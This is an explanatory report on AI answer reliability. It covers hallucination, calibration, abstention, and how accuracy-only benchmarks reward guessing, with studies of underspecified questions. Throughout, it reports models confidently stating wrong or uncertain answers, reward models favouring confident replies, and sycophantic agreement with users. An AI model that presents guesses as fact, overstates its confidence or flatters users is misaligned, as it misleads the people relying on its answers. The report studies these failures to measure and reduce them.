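# How everyday phrasing affects the reliability of AI answers: hallucination, overconfidence and safety

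## What makes an AI answer unreliable?

A large language model is a computer system that has learned from a very large body of text and generates its answers piece by piece. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a product that lets people converse with such a model. People write to chatbots much as they write to one another. They leave things out, misspell words, take things for granted and sometimes insist. Everyday phrasing means wording like this, used without trying to attack the system or improve its answers. Researchers have studied whether it changes the chance of a wrong answer, and whether the answer's own wording shows the change. But "unreliable" covers several faults, and researchers measure each one differently.

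### How a model produces an answer

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model first learns these probabilities in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next word across huge amounts of writing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that none of this writing is labelled true or false. Pretraining therefore favours continuations that resemble what people write. Very often the true statement is also the most likely one, because thousands of documents repeat it. When a fact is rare and follows no pattern, the model can still produce a false answer that looks plausible. OpenAI compares this to an image classifier, which can learn to tell cats from dogs but can't learn to identify a pet's birthday from a photograph,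 however much it is trained. Spelling and grammar do follow patterns, so the sentences in a false answer are usually well formed.

In a small demonstration for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT (GPT-5) answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked where the user had seen the abbreviation. Newer models have since replaced these, and later stages of training remove many errors of this kind, but the way developers score models also rewards guessing.

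### Hallucination, overconfidence and calibration

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) similarly defines it as fluent, grammatical text that is inaccurate or lacks external evidence. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates text that contradicts the user's material (such as a summary reporting that a regulator rejected a vaccine when the article reports an approval) from text that conflicts with real-world facts. Most everyday questions come without a document, so the second kind is the main concern.

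Researchers disagree about whether a wrong answer counts as a hallucination if it admits doubt. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the word only for confident errors. They would call "it may have been 1912, but I'm not sure" a hypothesis, even if the year is wrong. This narrower definition suits the study of everyday questions, because the asker can often judge an answer only by its wording. A model could avoid hallucinating under this definition by hedging every sentence, so Yona and colleagues require each hedge to reflect how uncertain the model is about that particular answer.

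Differing definitions also explain part of the dispute over whether hallucination is inevitable. Cossio reports a mathematical proof that every computable language model must hallucinate on some questions. The proof assumes that each question has a single correct output and counts any other output as a hallucination, which would normally include "I don't know". OpenAI says on its page that hallucination is not inevitable because a model can abstain, or reply without committing to an answer.

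Overconfidence is expressing more certainty than the rate of correct answers justifies. To detect it one needs many answers, because a single wrong answer given at 90% confidence proves nothing. Kalai and colleagues use the comparison with a weather forecaster, whose forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Calibration in a language model is the same agreement, between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to group size:

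ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the total. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 35 of them right, which is 70%, and gives another 50 at 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The gaps are 0.20 and zero, so the error is 0.10, and all of it comes from overconfidence in the answers that sounded surest.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still not help users decide which answers to check. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Users need discrimination, the ability of a confidence signal to separate right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.0.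 In the published work that Yona and colleagues reviewed, factual questions mostly gave values between 0.70 and 0.85.

### Three kinds of confidence

So far "confidence" has stood for a single number. In practice researchers read it from three places, and the readings often disagree.

Internal probabilities are the numbers the model computes while it generates text. On a multiple-choice question they are easy to interpret, since one can compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. In free text they are harder to interpret, because a low probability may only mean that the model could have worded the same fact differently. One remedy is to ask the question several times and see whether the answers agree. OpenAI's page reports that a widely used chatbot, asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, gave three different dates, all wrong. Anyone who asked repeatedly would have had reason to doubt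 the answers, but few people ask more than once.

A user can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. The model generates that percentage by the same next-token process as the rest of the reply.

Unprompted hedging is whether a model says "I think" or "might" when nobody has asked how certain it is. This is the signal of certainty that ordinary users see. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) note that products often hide the model's internal probabilities and that people don't talk in scores from 0 to 100. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), a weakness of relying on words is that they may reflect a learned communication style, regardless of the model's actual uncertainty.

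Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several of these signals in 23 open models of modest size (1 to 32 billion parameters), across seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across ten repeated answers, then hedges, then stated percentages. The percentages clustered on multiples of five. Some fell below 25% on questions with only four options, so the models could be underconfident as well as overconfident. Asking for a hedged answer also raised the average calibration error of the internal probabilities from 0.11 to 0.28.

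The results have two limitations for everyday use. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and let a smaller set of models reply freely, internal probabilities lost their advantage over hedges. The error was 0.54 for internal probabilities and 0.49 for hedges, and both are poor. The study also prompted the models to hedge, so its results do not show how chatbots hedge without being asked.

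*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording of AI answers helps tell wrong ones from right ones. In May 2026, the researchers put factual questions to five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), without asking about certainty, and coded the wording of the replies by hand. The wording predicted which answers were wrong barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers could not compare the wording with the models' internal probabilities because the service they used to run the models did not return them.

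Even a well-chosen hedge can be misread. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers what range of confidence each expression conveyed, and the English speakers' ranges averaged about 23 percentage points.

### Coverage and selective risk

Describing the performance of a model that may abstain takes two numbers. Coverage is the share of questions it attempts, and selective risk is the share of attempted answers that are wrong. For example, if a model attempts 80 of 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 20 out of 80, or 25%. It also answered 20% of all questions wrongly and 60% correctly, so a headline that gives only one of these figures can mislead.

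OpenAI's published results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much an accuracy score alone can leave out. The figures below are per 100 questions, with coverage and selective risk calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| | Attempted | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80 | 60 | 20 | 80% | 25% |
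| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 48 | 22 | 26 | 48% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 99 | 24 | 75 | 99% | 76% |

By accuracy o4-mini comes out slightly ahead. It also gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Low selective risk doesn't prove quality either, since a model can achieve it by refusing difficult questions. How many correct answers a model must withhold to lower its risk depends on its discrimination. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

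Abstention includes clarification requests, which ask for missing information instead of answering. How a study classifies these replies can change its results. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, two of the researchers rated the replies and agreed closely with each other, but they marked many clarification requests as wrong answers. A later check reclassified 247 of the 1,420 replies to factual questions as abstentions.

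### Three ways phrasing can matter

The wording of a question can affect the answer in three ways:

- It omits information. Sadi and colleagues took a question about Geronimo's tribe and reduced it to "Of which tribe was this chief?"
- It changes only the form. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" make the same request.
- It adds a belief or an instruction. "Sydney is the capital of Australia, right? One word, please" does both.

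Missing information and changes of form call for different standards of judgement. A question is underspecified if it has lost the information that fixes its answer, and the best reply may be a clarifying question. It is unfair to blame a model for failing to name the tribe of an unnamed chief, but fair to blame it for naming a tribe without saying which chief it assumed. A task-preserving variation changes only the form of a question and leaves the request and its acceptable answers the same, so if one wording gets a right answer and the other a wrong one, the system is at fault.

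Adding a belief to a question doesn't change the facts, but it gives the model something to agree with. Sycophancy means agreeing with or pleasing the user even when that makes the answer less accurate. Training may encourage it because developers tune models on human ratings, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer responses that agree with them. An instruction such as "one word, please" affects the answer differently, since it may leave no room for a hedge or a correction.

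Real messages mix all of these, and the boundaries between them are not always clear. A misspelling usually changes only the form of a question, but one that turns one medicine's name into another's changes the question itself.

This report does not cover deliberate attacks, mainly because attackers adapt their inputs to a system's defences and so pose a risk that need not follow the pattern of ordinary use (Zhao, 2026, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*). The risk from ordinary use depends on how often a wording occurs and how often it leads to a wrong answer, but an attacker needs only one wording that works, however rare it is among other users.

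### Reliability and safety

In engineering, reliability is the ability to deliver the required service without failure, under stated conditions and for a stated period. Zhao applies this definition to language models. The conditions include how users write, so if they write short, misspelt questions, a score on carefully edited questions does not establish how reliable the service is for them. Engineers describe the mix of requests in actual use with an operational profile, and use it to estimate the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the next request ends in a specified failure.

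Safety is freedom from intolerable harm, and a chatbot can have either safety or reliability without the other. A chatbot that gets one abbreviation in five wrong is unreliable, but it does almost no harm if the user can correct each error with a minute's search. An error rate of one in a thousand answers would please most engineers, but it doesn't make a chatbot safe if the one error is a dose of medicine ten times too high. Kalai and colleagues make the same contrast between an invented acronym and an invented weight limit for a lift.

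An average can hide rare but severe failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. It counts safety as one dimension of reliability but leaves it out of the overall score, because a system might behave well 99% of the time and do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. The separate safety score multiplies how often a system breaks a rule by how severe the breaches are, with a minor breach counting 0.25 and a severe one counting 1, and subtracts the result from 1. Ranking systems by this score can still mislead. A system with minor breaches in 20% of tasks scores 0.95, while a system with severe breaches in 1% of tasks scores 0.99 and looks safer. The paper avoids this problem by treating safety as a hard constraint, so a good average on other dimensions cannot make up for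 any decline in safety.

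## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Models can abstain, but they often guess instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens because pretraining leaves a model with errors that cleaning the data would not remove, and the tests developers use to judge their models then reward guessing. (Three of the four authors have worked for OpenAI.) The claim about pretraining is a mathematical result, but the evidence for the claim about tests, which is an argument about incentives, is less direct.

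### Errors that pretraining leaves behind

Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random falsehoods, and the task is to mark each one valid or invalid. Any language model can take this quiz. One marks a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off, which is one divided by the number of possible false statements. A model that rarely wrote falsehoods would give them low probabilities and would do well. So if nobody could do well on the quiz, the model must write falsehoods fairly often. Kalai and colleagues prove that

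error rate ≥ 2 × (quiz error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of false ones, and δ a measure of how badly calibrated the model is. The factor of 2 arises because each false statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but a model that passes it as valid must generate it with a probability above 1/|E|. The two terms after it are usually small. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. Pretraining also pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by a simple rescaling of its probabilities.

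A model can only guess at a fact that follows no pattern, such as a person's birthday, unless the training text contains it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often the training text lacks such facts, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The method uses the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. In a simplified setting, a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Obituaries and the minutes of town meetings are typical sources of such one-off facts.

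This doesn't account for every error. Models miscount the letters in a word because they process text as tokens rather than letters. Models have also often invented academic references, even though real references appear in many places and the rule about one-off facts therefore gives little reason to expect errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is consistent with their theorem, which only sets a minimum error rate, but it means that nobody can use the rule to decide which topics are safe to ask about.

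Errors in the training text explain only some of a model's errors. The proof assumes the text has none, and it still holds if the text contains many examples of "I don't know".

Models can guess even without randomness in decoding, the step in which the software picks each token, often partly at random. Always picking the most probable token would make answers more repeatable, but if the model has no information about someone's birthday, its most probable date is still a guess, and the user would get the same wrong date every time. This method would also weaken the theorem's guarantee, because a model used in this way is no longer calibrated and δ can be large.

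The theorem applies to pretrained models and depends on their calibration. Later training can deliberately break that calibration by teaching the model to say "I don't know" where the training text would have given an answer. Developers already do some of this, so the remaining question is why they don't do more.

### What a guess is worth

Developers compare versions of a model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks report accuracy. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 1% chance of being correct has an expected score of 0.01, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being correct. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds for every question graded this way, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

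Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining still earns 0. The expected score of answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call that threshold t. Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t). An examiner who wants answers only from models that are more than 75% likely to be right should set t at 0.75, which makes the penalty 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it should abstain. The table shows how the best choice for this model changes with the threshold.

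| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score of answering at p = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention, where t is the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the cautious model gets 0.75 points for saying "I don't know", while a guess would earn only 0.6 on average.

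Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that feature on influential leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench uses another model to grade replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could still score only 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6. Adding a separate test for hallucination doesn't change much if developers and customers keep choosing models by their accuracy on other tests.

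To see how this affects a developer's choices, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard in February 2026 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
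|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would have rejected it.

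Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. With the rule stated, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tested, including zero. At zero, however, the researchers replaced the safeguard with one that picked the better of the two answers, so that result should be read with some caution.

In the same experiments, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong when asked plainly, and abstained on the rest. When instructed to always make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The instruction to guess raised accuracy by about 6 points and errors by about 56.

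### Is scoring the main cause?

These experiments show that accuracy scores put cautious models at a disadvantage, but not that the scores caused today's models to guess. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules, and Kalai and colleagues varied only the instructions and the safeguard. Their results give some reason to doubt this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions unanswered and Gemini 3 Pro about 1%, although both developers compete on much the same leaderboards. Evidently, developers can train a model to abstain more if they accept lower accuracy scores.

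Dan Klein, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, blames developers' priorities. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, he calls chatbots "plausibility engines" and argues that their makers optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. Some research on training is consistent with his view. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's replies during training, often give higher scores to confident replies whether or not they are correct.

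Users' preference for confident answers can be seen as part of the incentive account, since user satisfaction is another score that "I don't know" lowers. If leaderboards are the main cause of guessing, changing how they score answers should reduce it, but if customers prefer confident answers, developers will still have a commercial reason to supply them after every benchmark has changed. Nobody seems to have measured how much each contributes, though neither effect is likely to be negligible.

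OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, however large the model, because some questions have no available answer. Accuracy scores will keep rewarding guesses on those questions, even if models learn more and search the web.

Kalai and colleagues also concede a weakness: in everyday questions, people rarely say how sure a chatbot should be before it answers. A model that abstains correctly when the question states a 3-point penalty for errors has shown that it can follow a rule, but a user who types a quick question about a medicine gives it no rule. The model has to work out from the context how serious an error would be. Grading that ability is difficult because the graders would first have to agree on how serious each error is.

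Stating the penalty did not stop the guessing either. The models mostly abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. Hidden scoring rules cannot fully explain this, since the models were given the rule. They must have either overestimated their chances of being right or failed to act on a sound estimate.

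### What training does to a model's confidence

Part of the overestimate seems to come from the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. The models, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had between 4 and 70 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but also raised the expected calibration error by 13.1 points. The chat template, the hidden markup that separates the user's messages from the assistant's, added another 2.7 points to that error. In each family, the error rose more for the smaller model. It went from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest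 Gemma and from 0.06 to 0.11 for the largest Llama.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that the models rated an answer as more likely to be correct when it appeared to be their own. They showed each tuned model a question with one of its four answer options and asked how likely that option was to be correct. The option appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message. The researchers did this for all four options, so three-quarters of the answers presented as the model's own were wrong, and many were answers it would never have chosen.

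The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be theirs. The average gap depended on how the researchers measured confidence:

- 16 points for the probability the model gave to the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct
- 18 points for a stated percentage
- 27 points for a choice from seven phrases running from "very low" to "very high".

Individual results ranged from 1.5 points for the largest Llama (stated percentages) to 46 points for the larger Qwen (phrases). The direction is a little surprising, because chatbots also tend to agree with their users.

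The proposed fix is to copy the model's answer into a user's message before asking how confident the model is. It needs no retraining, and it lowered the average calibration error by 10, 18 and 26 points on the three measures. Those figures probably overstate the benefit. Three of every four options were wrong, so any method that lowered confidence across the board would have improved calibration, even if it didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The fix also works only when someone asks for a confidence rating, which ordinary users seldom do, although a product could ask for them and show them the result.

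Confidence also varies with wording that has no obvious bearing on the answer. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, collected reasoning of this sort from seven open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. They then used regression to find the phrases that accompanied a high probability for the chosen option. Several of these would strike a human reader as signs of doubt. "Maybe" and "perhaps" went with higher confidence, and so did "hmm" and "wait" in phrases about the options or the answer. Terms for checking one's work, such as "let check" and "make mistake", went with lower confidence. (The method strips out short common words, hence the odd grammar.)

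Ozaki and colleagues then told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. Calibration error fell in six of the seven models and stayed the same in the other, which they take as evidence that the phrases cause overconfidence. That conclusion is hard to accept because calibration error also fell in five of the seven when they told the models to use the same phrases, which should have raised it. One of the five, Phi-4 mini, also dropped from 66% accuracy to 25%, so the instruction must have changed far more than its choice of words. The link between phrases and confidence looks real, but its cause remains unclear. In practice, a "perhaps" in a model's visible reasoning is poor evidence that the model is unsure.

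### How often the leading models answer wrongly

The models in these two studies are much weaker than the best ones available. The evidence on the best models comes from benchmarks that penalise errors and from system cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests each model on 6,000 questions from 42 topics and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. Abstaining neither raises nor lowers the score. The questions are meant to be unambiguous, unlike many everyday questions. When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum effort setting scored 43.

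That is a very large improvement in ten months, but the models still guess. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy on the list. Its score of 43 implies that it answered about 24% wrongly and abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 9% or so. When it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly three times out of four, so its high score comes mostly from how much it knows and not from abstaining when it doesn't know.

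Artificial Analysis also publishes this last proportion, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, and calls it the hallucination rate. The name is easy to misread, because a rate of 73% does not mean that 73% of the model's answers are false. In September 2026, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that almost always abstains when it lacks the answer.

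Anthropic's own tests show similar results. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers a test of difficult factual questions without web search. The model got 60.1% right and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right. In July 2026 Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

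OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) evaluates models on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error, which are closer to everyday use. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on these conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. The difference was largest at the settings that give the model the least time to reason. OpenAI notes that these conversations are unusually hard, so the error rates overstate how often the model errs in ordinary use.

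Newer models do not always abstain more often. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's when incorrect answers were subtracted from correct ones, but it would have ranked higher on a benchmark that counted only correct answers.

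## What happens when a question leaves something out?

The answer to "When is the next election?" depends on the country. People leave out such details because a human listener usually knows which country they mean. A chatbot may not have that information, and then it has to ask or guess. If training and testing reward guessing, we should expect it to guess. Researchers have tested this by deleting details from questions, restoring missing ones, and looking for patterns across hundreds of thousands of questions.

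### One question in two versions

Sadi and colleagues ran the most direct test. They wrote a second version of each of 142 factual questions, leaving out the main referent, the person or thing the question is about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief", and the accepted answer stayed the same. Both versions covered the same topics, so a difference between their results can't come from one set having harder topics. The researchers also preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they scored any replies.

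Seventy-eight of the questions covered general knowledge, and 64 covered specialist subjects or common misconceptions. The five models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super) each answered both versions of every question, which gave 710 replies per version.

| Outcome | Full question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
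| Clarification request or other abstention | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Selective risk | 39.1% | 52.0% |

Each model asked for clarification on 32% to 36% of the incomplete questions and guessed on the rest. The models gave wrong answers to a slightly smaller share of the incomplete questions than of the full ones. But when they did answer an incomplete question, they were wrong about 50% of the time, compared with about 40% for full questions.

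In 469 cases, a model answered both versions of a question. In 97 of these, the answer was right with the referent and wrong without it, and in 20 the reverse was true. The net loss was 77 correct answers, or 16 percentage points, and a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance. The effect varied a good deal by model. Selective risk, the error rate among the questions a model answers, rose from 42% to 60% for Gemma 3 but only from 41% to 44% for Nemotron 3 Super.

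Nearly half the guesses were right. Some of the shortened questions still contained enough clues to point to the answer and others did not, so the 13-point rise in selective risk is an average over mild and severe omissions.

Models answered specialist questions wrongly more often than general ones (57% against 34% of attempted answers), and a missing referent raised both error rates by about the same amount. The gap between subjects is hard to interpret because over half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a test designed to trick models into repeating popular errors. Another 14 questions came from multiple-choice tests and referred to options that the models never saw, so even the full versions had no fair answer. With those 14 excluded, selective risk (the share of attempted answers that were wrong) still rose from 34.1% to 48.8% when the referent was missing.

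### Did the wording show that the model was guessing?

Sadi and colleagues sorted answers by their wording into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally", or a plain statement) and assertive ("definitely"). Of the wrong answers, 75.3% were not hedged, but only 2.1% were assertive. The typical wrong answer was a plain sentence that read like a correct one.

Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedges were too rare to be much use as a warning, so their AUROC was only 0.56, where chance is 0.5.

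The models also did not hedge their wrong answers much more when the question was incomplete. They hedged 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to full ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The share of correct answers they hedged doubled, from 8.2% for full questions to 16.4% for incomplete ones. So the models added hedges to correct guesses at least as much as to wrong ones.

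A model could also have stated its assumption. "If you mean Geronimo, he was Apache" is only a few words longer than "Apache" and lets the user spot a misunderstanding at once. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) named an assumed referent or noted the missing context. The researchers counted these by searching for particular text strings, so they may have missed some.

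The scorers compared each answer with the key for the original question. An answer of "Lakota" that referred to Sitting Bull would have been true but still marked wrong. The 52% therefore includes both false statements and true statements about the wrong person, so it is not a hallucination rate in the usual sense.

### An audit that changed the result

The finding that models asked for clarification a third of the time depends on a later check, in which Sadi and colleagues reclassified 247 replies as abstentions. Both scorers had been marking clarification requests as incorrect, against the study's own rules, including all 19 in the sample they both scored. Their close agreement hid the mistake (Cohen's kappa was 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

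Before running the analysis, the researchers used an AI tool to help review 468 replies that contained wording typical of clarification or refusal. Of the labels they changed, 238 were for replies to incomplete questions, which had only 239 abstentions after the review. With the old labels, the clarification rate would have been close to zero and the error rate as high as 68%. An earlier public version of the study reported the uncorrected figures.

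The correction looks right, because "Which team do you mean?" is not a wrong answer, and the researchers published every changed label so that others can check it. Still, the correction means that preregistration protects these results less than it normally would. The hedging scores were also revised. The scorers agreed poorly at first (a kappa of 0.50), then perfectly after they reread the definitions and scored that column again.

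The study also has narrower limits. It covers English questions and five open-weight models, which the researchers ran through a single service at the lowest reasoning settings available. Every model received an instruction to answer "accurately and concisely", and a request to be concise may discourage both hedges and clarifying questions. Few people would open a conversation by asking about "this chief" without a photograph or an earlier message to explain it. Everyday omissions are usually smaller, such as a missing year or country. (The researchers also tested whether stating who is asking changes the answer, a separate matter from missing information.)

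### Patterns across 369,837 questions

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, looked for the same problem on a much larger scale, without deleting anything from the questions. They gathered 369,837 questions and had GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, check each one for 17 features that tend to confuse human readers, such as vagueness, negation and rare words. They then measured how often GPT-4o answered each question wrongly.

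Because models may have memorised published test questions, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each question and kept the first six paraphrases that stayed close enough to the original meaning. GPT-4o then answered each paraphrase. To decide whether an answer was a hallucination, the researchers used a score that combined an AI judge's verdict (60%) with two measures of textual similarity to the reference answer (40%). They labelled a question "safe" if none of its six paraphrases led to a hallucination, "borderline" if one to three did, and "risky" if four or more did.

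The researchers then estimated how each feature was related to a question's odds of falling into a riskier category. An odds ratio above 1 means that questions with the feature had higher odds.

| Feature of the question | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 |
| Complex clauses | 1.76 |
| Negation | 1.36 |
| Words such as "it" or "that" which refer back to something | 1.24 |
| Rare words | 1.10 |
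| Clear purpose | 0.85 |
| Answerability | 0.33 |

An odds ratio of 2.38 means that the odds of an error are 2.38 times as high, not the probability. If 25% of specific questions were risky, the odds would be 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 2.38 gives a probability of about 44%.

These are correlations, and it is easy to read too much into some of them. The odds ratios in the table don't account for which dataset a question came from. Only 8% of questions were risky when they came with a passage containing the answer, against 45% when the model had to answer freely from memory. Vague questions may look riskier simply because they are more common in the harder formats. Watson and colleagues therefore also compared questions that were similar in dataset, format and other features. The paper's most persuasive result is that lack of specificity still went with a rise of 20 to 21 percentage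 points in the chance of a risky label. In the same comparison, complex clauses went with a rise of 8 to 10 points.

The result for answerability is much less informative. The researchers count a question as answerable if it has a verifiable answer, which rules out "Should I move to New York?" A model would be expected to miss the reference answer when a question has no verifiable answer. Answerable and unanswerable questions also differed too much in other ways to compare fairly. The result for complex clauses is a bit puzzling, because a higher simple count of clauses was associated with lower risk (an odds ratio of 0.77). Extra clauses can presumably add useful context as well as cause confusion.

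Another problem is that GPT-4o both labelled the questions and answered them. If it misunderstood a question, it might label it as vague and also answer it wrongly, which would create a correlation even if a person found the question clear. The questions also come from 13 test datasets, which include trivia quizzes, school science exams and mathematics problems. They are much tidier than what people type into chatbots, although Watson and colleagues describe them as real-world queries.

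### Putting the missing information back

If missing information causes errors, restoring it should remove some of them. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) tried this in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* with four well-known sets of test questions. They used a small language model to label 3,824 questions as fully specified or underspecified. By its labels, 15.9% of the questions in TriviaQA, a quiz set, were underspecified, as were 53.4% of those in FRAMES, which require several steps of reasoning. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did significantly worse on the underspecified questions in all four sets.

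The researchers then had each of the two models rewrite the underspecified questions to make them complete, and gave the rewrites to the other model to answer. The table gives the F1 score, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

| Test set | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
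| Natural Questions | 37.0% | 57.3% | 38.8% | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% | 51.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% | 83.6% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% | 41.6% | 37.1% | 46.5% |

Scores rose by 8 to 20 points in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Gemini on TriviaQA, where quiz writers had usually supplied enough detail. When an AI judge graded the answers for meaning instead of shared words, all eight scores rose, by 3 to 24 points.

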